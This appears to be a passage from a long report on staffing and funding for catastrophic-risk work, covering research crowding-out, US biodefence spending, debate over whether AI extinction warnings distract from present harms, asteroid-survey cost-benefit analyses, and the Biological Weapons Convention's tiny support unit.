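Researchers can crowd each other out even when funding doesn't increase. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) models a fixed number of researchers who each choose the problem that offers them the highest expected reward.

Suppose two researchers can each choose to work on a malaria vaccine that would save 300 lives or a tuberculosis test that would save 120. Someone working alone has a 50% chance of success on either problem, and two people working together have a 60% chance. One researcher on each problem would save 210 lives in expectation, while two on the vaccine would save 180. But if both work on the vaccine and share the credit equally, each can expect credit for 90 lives, compared with 60 for working on the test alone. If they choose based on credit, both will work on the vaccine, and 30 fewer lives will be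 saved in expectation.

The full model includes many research problems, and researchers must spend effort to move to a new one whenever somebody solves the one they are working on. Each researcher who joins a popular problem ignores the effort rivals will need to start again elsewhere, and the value of leaving a good problem for later. People keep joining the best problems until those are no more rewarding than the worst problem that anyone still works on. The total value of research then falls to what it would be if everyone worked on that worst problem.

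Using estimates of patent values and a switching cost of $1 million, Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that researchers produce about 28% of the value they could. As the switching cost approaches zero, the figure falls to about 17%. The direction of the error is more believable than its size, which depends heavily on assumptions about switching. If switching is completely free, the loss disappears, and in a version of the model where researchers never switch, the best division of people is at most about 20% better than the one they choose.

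This model supports the objection when a catastrophic risk has become fashionable. If journals and funders reward papers on AI takeover more than equally valuable papers on malaria, too many people will write about AI takeover. But the model assumes that the reward for solving a problem is proportional to its value to society, which is not true of preventing a catastrophe. Where the work is badly paid and obscure, it will attract too few people. Funders can correct either error by paying more for work on valuable problems that researchers avoid, as governments do when they subsidise drugs for rare diseases.

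### Whose money it was

In the worked example, adding 1,000 researchers to a field of 1,000 costs $300 million a year and averts 80,000 expected deaths for each year of the programme. If the money comes from a budget for mosquito nets, about 75,000 people who would have lived die, and the programme is barely worthwhile. If it comes from spending on safety rules that prevent one death for every $10 million, the loss is 30 lives. The programme's net benefit therefore depends heavily on which budget pays for it, and that can be hard to establish even when the accounts are public.

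After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the US government rapidly expanded research on biological weapons. In March 2005, *Science* published an open letter to the director of the NIH in which 758 microbiologists said that this biodefence work was displacing research of greater importance to public health. The signatories thought that research on tuberculosis and antibiotic-resistant pneumonia, for example, was losing money (UCSF, 2005).

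The signatories compared grants from 1996–2000 with grants from 2001 to January 2005. The second period was eight months shorter, so the table's last column compares the number of grants per year.

| Subject of the grants | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change in total | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely biological weapons | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many | 17 times as many |
| Other microbes that cause disease | 627 | 457 | −27% | −16% |
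| Microbes used as models in basic research | 490 | 289 | −41% | −32% |

Correcting for the shorter period makes the falls smaller but doesn't remove them. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of the NIH that made these grants, also objected in its *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) that the signatories had counted grants from only four review panels, when as many as 30 handled work on bacterial physiology. They had also searched for words in project summaries, and some summaries mention "plague" without describing research on the plague bacterium.

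NIAID argued mainly that the biodefence money was additional. The government had already decided to spend about $1.5 billion on biodefence research in 2003, and if NIAID had not received it, another agency would have. Between 2000 and 2005, NIAID's biodefence budget rose from $33 million to $1,658 million. Its budget for everything else rose by 52%, about the same as the 50% rise in non-biodefence spending across the whole NIH. Funding for tuberculosis research, one of the signatories' own examples, more than doubled between 2000 and 2004, partly with biodefence money.

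This is good evidence that biodefence did not drain the rest of NIAID's budget. It doesn't show that particular subjects kept their funding, since a growing total can hide a fall in basic work on model microbes. NIAID's own figures also include a small decline in non-biodefence project grants, from 3,478 in 2003 to an estimated 3,280 in 2005, while biodefence grants rose from 491 to 887. NIAID attributed the decline to the rising cost of each grant at a time when its budget growth had slowed. Miller, in *Biodefense spending by the numbers*, compared the two sides' data and wrote that it was "certainly not a clear picture".

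The signatories had also said that investigators were leaving other work, which additional money does not address. NIAID replied that these investigators would still add to knowledge of infectious disease, and that influenza researchers had helped with SARS without harming influenza research, but it did not deny that people were moving. A microbiologist who moves from tuberculosis to anthrax brings some useful knowledge, but tuberculosis labs still have to find a replacement.

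Before most of the money arrived, Noll predicted that more defence-related research would not reduce other research in the long term, and would probably increase it after a few years. The budgets up to 2005 fit that forecast, although the NIH budget was doubling at the time, which raised funding for almost everything.

Later evidence suggests that the biodefence money bought less than people expected. *Pathogen Security* describes a study by Dias and colleagues of research on anthrax and Ebola. Researchers published more papers per year after 2001, but the number of papers per million dollars fell from 17 to 3 for anthrax and from 14 to 6 for Ebola. For *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside the new security rules, it fell from 26 to 17. Rising costs throughout microbiology can therefore explain only part of the change. Security rules, expensive laboratories, a shift towards developing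 vaccines and the higher wages that Goolsbee describes could all have contributed.

COVID-19 is a clearer case of displacement. *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research* found that publications on the disease surged while publications and funding in unrelated areas of biomedicine dropped significantly, with clinical trials particularly affected. But lockdowns closed laboratories and kept patients away from hospitals, so competition from COVID-19 research was not the only cause. The pandemic also forced researchers to move within weeks, whereas a field that grows over ten years gives other fields time to train replacements.

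### Whether warnings of catastrophe distract people

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and other critics argue that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from people AI is harming now. Their argument can hold even if catastrophe is possible. AI systems already reproduce biases in decisions about people's lives, and people already use them to make deepfake pornography and spread misinformation. Victims of these harms can testify, and legislators could act on them this year. But legislatures have limited time, and a company would rather discuss what a future product might do than take responsibility for what its current one has done. The public may also forget the executives who chose to build and sell the machine if it imagines the danger as a machine that escapes control.

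The people most exposed to present harms may have little influence over the debate. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes this argument about the global South, citing Kenya, where misinformation was a serious problem even before modern chatbots. It also reports that Britain's House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors of *Nature* took the same side in 2023.

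*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms and finds several of its steps weak. One step is the claim that these warnings feed hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that faster AI development then made people more worried about extinction. Even if the warnings did increase investment, they would not necessarily reduce work on present harms. The paper accepts that some distraction is possible, particularly when executives resist regulation and promise to regulate themselves, or when a warning is very abstract and plays down current harms.

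Psychologists call a more general version of this idea the finite pool of worry. If people can worry about only so much at once, more fear of extinction should leave less concern for bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that prediction in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

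Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. The last column gives the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

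| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
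| Likelihood of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one of the six ratings fell, in the second experiment, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. It did not recur in the third and largest experiment, where participants in every group also considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

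This result is fairly strong evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. But survey participants can rate every danger as serious, while a newspaper editor with one front page or a parliamentary committee with ten hearings has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open whether the warnings draw funding, expertise and regulators' attention away from present harms. To test the critics' claim about institutions, researchers would have to compare the hearings, staff and grants devoted to present harms before and after the warnings became prominent.

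Warnings about extinction may also be too weak to take up much of the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not mobilised people for long, and that concern about AI rises more in response to messages about jobs, relationships or mental health. Specialists also do not divide neatly into those concerned about present harms and those concerned about catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three kinds of AI risk that concerned them most for 2025–2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (27%), centralisation of power (24%) and disinformation (22%), followed by the loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities (both just under 22%). Some of these harms are already happening and some could become catastrophic.

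### Work that serves both purposes

A laboratory that tests wastewater for new pathogens will also find influenza and polio. Such benefits reduce the opportunity cost, so the formula can include them by subtracting their value from *c*. If a surveillance researcher costs $3 million over ten years and does $2 million worth of good against ordinary disease, the net cost is $1 million. The best workforce then triples, from 385,000 to about 1.15 million. If the ordinary benefits exceed $3 million, the post is worth funding even if no catastrophe occurs, as Shulman and Thornley claim of their pandemic measures.

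Hospital reporting systems and general-purpose tests are of some use every winter, but a sensor that detects only the agents terrorists might use is nearly useless in a city that terrorists never attack. *Biosurveillance* says that the American government could not afford to put such sensors everywhere.

Work on present-day AI may similarly reduce both current harms and existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing systems could raise existential risk by making other dangers worse, even if they never become as intelligent as people. For example, a researcher who makes it harder to spread false information with AI helps people now, and might also help a government keep the public's trust during a future pandemic.

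Agencies have an incentive to overstate how much research on catastrophic risks also helps with more certain harms. NIAID counted work on drug-resistant tuberculosis and influenza as biodefence research, which was scientifically reasonable but also helped it answer its critics. A funder can check such a claim by estimating a project's benefit for each purpose separately. A project that is mediocre against both malaria and engineered pandemics may achieve less than two specialised projects.

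The damage is also limited because the fields are small. The world has several million researchers. If the number is five million, a field of 1,000 people employs one in 5,000 of them, and growing to 10,000 would take another 0.18%. Even if every recruit left valuable work, the rest of science would hardly shrink. But the 385,000 researchers in the worked example would be nearly 8% of the total, which is too many for this argument to apply.

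Even a small field can seriously harm the specialities it recruits from, because its recruits don't come evenly from all of science. If 9,000 new pandemic researchers all came from a speciality of 20,000 microbiologists, that speciality would lose 45% of its people. Recruiting engineers, statisticians and new graduates as well would spread the loss, and so would hiring over ten years instead of two.

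## Asteroid defence and the staffing of a measurable risk

Asteroid defence employs so few people that it can hardly have crowded out other work. David Morrison, a NASA scientist, once said that a local McDonald's had more staff behind its counter on a typical night than the whole world had searching for dangerous asteroids. Astronomy's *Watching over the night* (2004) reported that this was no longer true, but listed only six search programmes, five with telescopes in the United States and one in Australia.

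### The first survey

In 1992, at the request of Congress, a NASA workshop chaired by Morrison produced *The Spaceguard Survey*, which proposed a network of six telescopes with 2.5-metre mirrors. According to Morrison's *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids* (2005), a 1995 study led by the astronomer Gene Shoemaker described how to do the survey with smaller telescopes and modern electronic detectors. In 1998 NASA adopted that study's goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years. Asteroids much larger than that could cause a global catastrophe.

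Astronomers knew of about 200 such asteroids in 1998, some 20% of the total, according to Astronomy's *How we track near-Earth asteroids* (2025). Five years later they had found nearly 60%. NASA was spending only about $3 million a year on the search, and the Air Force lent telescopes. Discover's *The Asteroid Hunters* gives NASA's spending in the mid-2000s as $4.1 million a year, enough for at most 41 salaries of $100,000. But nearly a thousand amateurs also had permission to submit discoveries, and they did much of the tracking of newly found asteroids without pay, so the budget understates the labour involved.

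### Frequency multiplied by deaths

Astronomers calculate the hazard by multiplying how often asteroids of a given size hit Earth by how many people each impact would kill. In 1992 they thought an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe happened about once in a million years and could kill a billion people. That is an average of 1,000 deaths a year, although almost every year has none.

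NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) calculated the average yearly deaths from asteroids of each size. For example, the team estimated that about 36 asteroids roughly 1.6 kilometres wide had orbits passing close to Earth's. Each had about an 8.4-in-a-billion chance of hitting Earth in a given year, so one of them would hit about every 3.3 million years. The team assumed that such an impact would kill 10% of the world's 6 billion people, which gives about 185 deaths a year on average.

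The table shows some of the asteroid sizes that could have global effects. Its last two columns give the team's forecast for 2008, when the first survey was due to end.

| Diameter | Average time between impacts | Share of humanity killed | Expected deaths a year | Share still undiscovered | Expected deaths a year from undiscovered asteroids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 km | 3.3 million years | 10% | 185 | 25% | 45 |
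| 2 km | 5.6 million years | 20% | 214 | 16% | 34 |
| 2.5 km | 9.7 million years | 30% | 187 | 5% | 9 |
| 4 km | 29 million years | 50% | 105 | 0% | 0 |
| 10 km | 250 million years | 90% | 21 | 0% | 0 |
| All sizes with global effects | | | 1,011 | | 88 |

An asteroid 10 kilometres wide would kill far more people than one 2 kilometres wide, but such impacts are so rare that they account for only a tenth as many expected deaths. The share of humanity killed is the least certain column, since nobody has seen a large impact. Under other plausible assumptions about that share, the total of 1,011 ranged from 322 to 3,065.

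Smaller asteroids hitting land added about 61 deaths a year to the estimate. The team also counted 182 people a year in the path of tsunamis, but expected most of them to escape and perhaps a tenth to die.

Morrison thinks the average number of deaths a year means little to most people. Society needs to know when and where the next impact will happen, and only a search can find that out. This is a good reason to look for individual asteroids, but a government still needs the average to decide how much the search is worth.

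### How the 2003 study chose a survey

The 2003 team had to decide whether NASA should go on to look for smaller asteroids. It compared the existing survey with 28 alternatives, from single telescopes on the ground to telescopes in orbits like Venus's. It valued a life at $1.6 million, by scaling the American figure of about $7 million to average world income, and added an allowance for economic damage. The table shows three of the systems, with benefits calculated from the returns the team reported.

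| System | Cost with ten years of operation | Benefit over 10 years | Benefit over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINEAR, the main existing survey | $12.5 million | $2.3 billion | $11 billion |
| New 1-metre telescope in Hawaii | $35 million | $4.1 billion | $32 billion |
| 1-metre telescope in a Venus-like orbit | $328 million | $4.4 billion | $46 billion |

Every search system repaid its cost within a year of starting work, except in a few cases that used the lowest estimates of the hazard, where it took a year or two longer. The highest estimate of the risk remaining after the first survey was about 14 times the lowest, while estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of more than 600. Disagreement about the danger therefore mattered much less to the case for searching for asteroids than it does to the case for work on AI risk.

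But if every option passes a cost-benefit test, the test cannot choose between them. The team therefore set a target, which was to remove 90% of the risk from asteroids less than a kilometre wide. To do that, astronomers would have to catalogue 90% of the potentially hazardous ones at least 140 metres wide. Several systems could manage it in 7 to 20 years for $236–397 million, and would reduce the remaining risk from about 300 casualties a year to fewer than 30. (These totals count everyone in a tsunami's path.)

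The 90% figure was a judgement, but the team's figures support spending more than the minimum. The telescope in the Venus-like orbit costs $293 million more than the one in Hawaii and yields about $150 million a year in extra benefits once the ten-year survey is over. The team adjusted for inflation but did not otherwise discount benefits, even those a century away. Discounted at 7% a year, the extra benefits are worth about $1.1 billion at the start of the survey, still more than three times the extra cost.

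In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization* (Stokes, Barbee and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2003 study as the basis for Congress's directions on the subject. This is a rare case in which a calculation of expected loss helped to set a government's goal, although it did not set the budget. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) found that the administration had not asked for new money to meet the goal, Congress had not approved any, and NASA had made little progress in five years.

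In 2010 a task force advising NASA called for a Planetary Defense Coordination Office and a programme costing $250–300 million a year, according to *Planetary Defense Coordination Office Proposed to Fight Asteroids*. NASA set up an office of that name in 2016, and The American Scholar's *Asteroid Hunters* describes it as a small programme. By late 2025, five years after the deadline, astronomers had found about 45% of the asteroids in the 140-metre class.

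### Why a few observers were enough

The Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona, one of three surveys that now search full-time, has eight full-time observers, who work alone at night. One of them, David Rankin, describes the work in Smithsonian magazine's *From a Remote Observatory, He’s Defending Our Planet*. He chooses a band of sky, and the telescope photographs it repeatedly until morning. Software removes the stars and known asteroids and shows him whatever else seems to have moved. About 99% of these candidates are noise, and Rankin picks out the real ones.

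The count of eight leaves out the people who write the software, maintain the telescopes and calculate orbits, as well as everyone at the other surveys. But it is larger than the number on duty, because an observer works about 12 nights between one full moon and the next, so each telescope needs at least two. Morrison compared numbers of people on duty, and by that measure Catalina might still have fewer than a McDonald's counter.

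More reviewers would find few additional near-Earth objects. Catalina's observers check the 20 most likely candidates in each patch of sky, and past data suggest that these include 98% of the near-Earth objects the survey detects. Since October 2023, the survey has posted the next 20 online for volunteers to check. *Astronomy* reports that more than 7,000 people had taken part and had found three new near-Earth objects and about 3,500 other asteroids. Rankin has found as many as 40 new objects in one night.

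A bigger telescope doesn't need many more people. SpaceNews reported an early plan for what became the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile. Construction and data processing would cost $125 million, and running the telescope would require a technical and support staff of 20 and about $3 million a year.

The problem is also unusually well defined. Paul Chodas, who directs NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies, compares the search to tagging fish in a lake. If 90% of the fish in a new catch already have tags, then about 90% of the fish in the lake have them too. Astronomers can estimate how many asteroids they have yet to find in the same way. Once they have an asteroid's orbit, they can usually predict its path for a century or more, so they rarely need to find it again.

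The workforce formula would have badly overestimated how many people this field needed. At $1 million per life, NASA's estimate of 1,011 expected deaths a year comes to about $10 billion a decade. If each doubling of the workforce removed 20% of the risk (an invented figure), the formula would give a workforce of about 970 people at $3 million each. NASA found most of the large asteroids with a budget that could have paid for about 40 people. The formula doesn't account for the search having an end.

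### Staffing a largely solved problem

Finding asteroids lowers the estimated risk because most turn out to be harmless, and there would be years to deflect one that wasn't. On the 2003 figures, finding all the remaining large asteroids would avert at most 88 expected deaths a year, after the first survey had accounted for more than 900. A second programme as expensive as the first would therefore be worth less than a tenth as much.

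Rankin says that astronomers have found over 99% of the hazardous asteroids at least a kilometre wide. Discoveries have slowed as a result, and Rankin has found only two of that size since joining the survey in 2019.

The search still needs some staff. The National Research Council recommends continuing it even after it reaches its goals, because collisions can change asteroids' orbits and new objects arrive from further out. Comets with very long orbits are especially difficult because astronomers may see one only months before it arrives. In NASA's 2003 figures, these comets accounted for about ten expected deaths a year, which was about 1% of the original hazard but more than a tenth of what remained from large asteroids.

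Some effort could also move from searching to deflection. In 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft hit the 160-metre asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by 32 minutes. The astronomer David Jewitt estimates that an asteroid ten times as wide would need 1,000 such spacecraft for the same small change in speed. Dreier (2023) says a deflection mission would need a decade or more of preparation, so waiting for a threat before hiring any engineers would be risky. But astronomers have found nearly all the largest asteroids and none is on course to hit Earth, which limits what a large standing workforce could achieve.

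A problem can also be further from solved than it looked. Stokes and colleagues estimated a remaining risk of 180 casualties a year in 2023, about 95% of them (roughly 170) from impacts with global effects. That is almost twice the 88 a year that the 2003 team had forecast for 2008, even though astronomers had found more asteroids in the meantime. The newer study used better models of the damage and attributed almost none of the remaining risk to tsunamis, which had accounted for more than half in the 2003 estimate.

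### What further searching would buy

Stokes and colleagues valued the remaining risk at about $757 million a year. They found that several systems could complete 90% of the 140-metre catalogue in 9 to 25 years for $750 million to $2 billion, and bring the remaining risk below 80 casualties a year. If the dollar value falls in proportion, the benefit is at least $420 million a year, which would repay the cost two to five years after the catalogue was complete.

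At that cost, averting 100 casualties a year for a century works out at $75,000–200,000 per casualty, assuming that somebody deflects every threatening asteroid or evacuates its target at no further expense. This is far below the American value of a statistical life. It is more than Newberry's figure of $31,600 per life for past surveys, as expected, since astronomers have already found the most dangerous asteroids. Mosquito nets cost less than either, at about $4,000 per life.

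Most of this benefit would come from the few large asteroids the search found along the way. Smaller impacts on land account for about 5% of the 180 casualties, or nine a year.

Stokes and colleagues concluded that the 140-metre goal requires a telescope in space. In its coverage of the National Research Council's work, SpaceNews described one proposal that would cost roughly $500 million and find 75% of these objects within five years, but take another five to reach 90%.

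NASA is now building such a telescope, NEO Surveyor, which will detect asteroids by their heat and so can find those that reflect little sunlight. In late 2025, Busiek, writing for the University of California, reported that Amy Mainzer, the astronomer leading the mission's design, had warned that proposed budget cuts could jeopardise the work. The launch was then due in 2027. According to NASA's *NEO Surveyor's Sunshade Gets Inspected* (2026), engineers were still preparing the sunshade, the spacecraft's largest component, in October 2026.

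### The weeks of 2024 YR4

Around Christmas 2024, astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered an asteroid about 60 metres wide, named 2024 YR4. Early in 2025, astronomers put the chance that it would hit Earth in 2032 as high as 1 in 33. The International Asteroid Warning Network issued its most serious alert since it was created in 2013. The asteroid reached level 3 on the ten-point Torino scale, which combines the chance of an impact with the damage it would do. After several more weeks of tracking, astronomers established that it would miss Earth, and its rating fell to zero. In December 2025, Astronomy magazine still put its chance of hitting the Moon at 1 in 25.

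The probability rose before it fell because of how astronomers narrow down an orbit. Suppose the first observations show only that an asteroid will cross Earth's path somewhere along a million-kilometre line that includes Earth. Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so if every position on the line is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1.3%. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and it still includes Earth, the chance rises to 3.2%. Once the line no longer includes Earth, the chance drops to zero. A rising probability is therefore normal for an asteroid that will pass fairly close, and most such alarms end in a miss.

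The alarm was still worth taking seriously. The 2003 study's figures imply that an asteroid of this size would kill about 11,000 people on average if it hit a random point on Earth. With a 1 in 33 chance of impact, this one asteroid carried about 330 expected deaths, compared with seven a year from all asteroids of similar size.

Astronomers also had little time, because after early 2025 the asteroid would be out of sight until 2028, which would have left only four years to deflect it. The James Webb Space Telescope, which NASA built for other purposes, took images of it. An observatory can redirect a telescope within days, but nobody can recruit and train an orbit specialist in the few weeks that such an alarm lasts. Some staff are therefore employed in quiet years so that they are available when an alarm comes, and a count of the asteroids they find will understate their value.

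## Biosecurity and who works on the worst biological risks

The number of people who work on biological risks depends heavily on which work is counted, because this work overlaps with ordinary medicine and public health. People who search for asteroids are fairly easy to count because most of them do little else at work.

The narrowest useful definition covers people whose main aim is to prevent pandemics that could kill a large share of humanity. Nobody has counted them, but there are probably a few hundred worldwide, because the specialist research centres, charities and government offices are few and small. Biodefence, or protection against deliberate attacks with germs, employs more people. NIAID had 887 biodefence project grants in 2005. If each paid for four people (an invented figure), about 3,500 people worked on them.

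Public health is larger still. The Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists' 2021 *Epidemiology Capacity Assessment* counted 4,136 epidemiologists in American state health departments, some of whom study cancer or injuries. Including nurses, laboratory technicians and inspectors makes the total much higher. *Staffing Up* (2021), by the de Beaumont Foundation and the Public Health National Center for Innovations, estimated that state and local health departments needed 80,000 more full-time staff, an increase of nearly 80%, which implies that they had about 100,000. Worldwide, public health and academic research on infectious disease must together employ hundreds of thousands of people.

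| Who is counted | Rough number |
|---|---|
| Specialists in civilisation-threatening pandemics, worldwide | A few hundred |
| People on NIAID biodefence grants, 2005 | 3,500 |
| Epidemiologists in US state health departments, 2021 | 4,136 |
| US state and local public health staff | 100,000 |
| Everyone in public health and infectious disease research, worldwide | Hundreds of thousands |

If the 100,000 American public health workers spend 1% of their time on work that would matter in the worst pandemics, they supply 1,000 FTE, more than all the specialists combined. But they spend that time on whatever their departments need this year, and probably none of it on screening orders for synthetic DNA. A funder considering hiring someone to work on DNA screening should count the people who already do that, and can ignore all five rows of the table.

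### Four posts and 471

People who think the world neglects biological risks often compare two treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and has 189 member states. It has no organisation to carry it out, only a support unit inside the United Nations disarmament office in Geneva. The member states decided in 2022 to enlarge this unit from three people to four, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). (The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) names five of the unit's staff and an intern, so money from outside the regular budget may pay for an extra post.)

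The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague implements the chemical treaty. Its revised draft budget for 2025 lists 471 fixed-term posts, about 118 times as many as the biological treaty's support unit has (OPCW, 2024). Its member states approved spending of €82.9 million for 2026 (OPCW, 2025). In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the biological treaty's yearly budget at $1.4 million, less than the turnover of an average McDonald's.

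An engineered virus might kill a large share of humanity, but a chemical attack could hardly do so, because nerve gas doesn't spread from person to person. If governments had staffed the treaties according to the worst each weapon could do, the biological treaty would have more people. The staffing gap therefore doesn't show that governments think chemical weapons are the greater danger.

Most of the gap comes from what each treaty requires. The chemical treaty provides for inspectors, who check that countries destroy their weapons and that chemical plants aren't making new ones. The OPCW plans 210 industry inspections for 2026. Its verification and inspection programmes have 211 posts, or 45% of the total, and 103 of those are in inspection teams. Many of the other posts exist because the OPCW is a separate organisation with its own headquarters. It has 90 people in administration, 44 in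 confidentiality and security, and 29 in language services. A small unit inside the United Nations needs hardly any of these.

A fairer comparison would count only OPCW staff who do similar work to the support unit, which organises meetings, helps countries pass the necessary laws and collects their annual reports on laboratories and biodefence programmes. The OPCW has eight people who help countries carry out the treaty, nine who serve its governing bodies (excluding language staff) and 24 who handle countries' declarations. These 41 people are still about ten times as many as the support unit's four in Geneva, who deal with almost as many member states.

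Verification is also harder for biological weapons than for chemical ones. A country must make nerve gas by the tonne to have a militarily useful stock, but it can grow a large stock of bacteria from one vial, using equipment that also makes vaccines. The support unit describes biological weapons as relatively easy to develop, transfer and conceal. Inspectors might therefore find less in biological laboratories than in chemical plants, which would lower the value of each inspector's post. Negotiators spent years on a legally binding protocol to add inspections to the biological treaty, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

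### The talks of 2026

In 2022, the treaty's members set up a working group to look for ways to strengthen it, including through verification. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Its seventh session ended in December 2025 without a final report, according to CBW Events' daily account of the negotiations, *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). The annual meeting of member states opened the following Monday and was meant to last three days, but the members could not agree on a programme of work and closed it on the first day.

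CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) calls the progress made in February modest. The August session went better, and by its end negotiators had formally or informally agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure may make the talks look closer to success than they are, because no country is bound by what it has agreed until all countries accept the whole text, and the remaining 6.5% includes some of the hardest points.

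Countries still disagreed about whether new bodies under the treaty should decide by consensus and what powers the annual meeting should have. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification, as CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) recounts. The United States also resisted letting donors that are not member states pay for new work. Such a restriction would exclude the European Union, which has given over €14 million to support the treaty since 2006, according to UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office.

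The group's last session was scheduled for 7–11 December 2026. In a video message on the opening day, Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the treaty still had no way to verify compliance and that artificial intelligence was making biological weapons easier to develop (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, had warned in August that the whole process risked "imploding" without an agreement. A full review conference is due in 2027.

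If adopted in full, the draft would create one body to advise on science and another to help countries cooperate, but no inspectorate. Its passage on verification sets out what further discussions might cover. The two bodies would need some staff, but CBW Events reports that in December 2025 many delegations were already finding it hard to agree on higher national contributions, so the likely increase is a few posts rather than hundreds.

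### American biodefence after 2001

A few weeks after the United States rejected the protocol, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. Ari Schuler's *Billions for Biodefense* (2004) put federal spending on civilian biodefence at $414 million in 2001 and the request for 2005 at $7.6 billion, about 18 times as much.

The workforce formula would justify an 18-fold increase if the 2001 anthrax attack had made a catastrophe seem 18 times more likely. The attack showed that somebody had the spores and was willing to use them, so a sensible official might have judged further attacks several times more likely. But anthrax rarely passes between people, so the letters were much weaker evidence about a pandemic that could kill billions. Perhaps spending had been far too low before 2001 and the attack only made that obvious. In that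 case, spending should have stayed high afterwards unless the danger fell or the work was finished.

The main federal grants for public health emergencies fell from $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020, according to Trust for America's Health, a non-profit that tracks this funding. After inflation, that is a cut of about half. In July 2020, KFF Health News and the Associated Press reported that state and local health departments had lost at least 38,000 jobs since the recession of 2008. Meanwhile, reading and synthesising DNA had become much cheaper, which if anything made an engineered pandemic more likely.

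The number of epidemiologists in state health departments fell by 12% between 2004 and 2009, to 2,193, then rose to 3,370 by 2017. Outbreaks of Ebola and Zika brought emergency money during the rise, so it does not show that states were steadily preparing for something worse.

Covid-19 started the cycle again. In 2021, the Biden administration announced over $7 billion, most of it temporary, to hire and train public health workers. In March 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services moved to cancel about $11 billion in pandemic-era grants, saying the pandemic was over, and several states challenged this in court. That month it also announced 10,000 job cuts, including about 2,400 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, some of which it later reversed. In August 2025, it began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million because it doubted that such vaccines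 worked well enough against respiratory viruses.

The department's reason for cancelling the grants is the clearest sign that staffing has followed recent events. The end of one pandemic doesn't make the next one less likely. The doubts about mRNA vaccines concern tractability instead, and evidence that a method doesn't work would be a good reason to move people off it at any stage of the cycle. Many vaccine scientists disagreed with those doubts, partly because mRNA vaccines are quick to redesign for a new virus.

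Expanding the workforce after a crisis and then cutting it also wastes money. Suppose a government employs 2,000 people on pandemic preparation for five years after a crisis and 500 for the next fifteen. For the same wage bill, it could employ 875 people every year. If returns are logarithmic, the steady workforce would achieve more in an average year, and the gain would be nearly a third of the gain from doubling a workforce. The advantage is probably larger, because this calculation ignores the cost of training people who then leave.

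### Three estimates of the risk

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie asked whether it was worth spending money to reduce biological risks that could cause human extinction. They estimated the probability of extinction from these risks in three ways.

One of the three estimates came from a survey of people at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. Their median estimate of the chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100 was 2%. This is probably the most inflated of the three, because people who go to such a conference are unlikely to think the risk is negligible.

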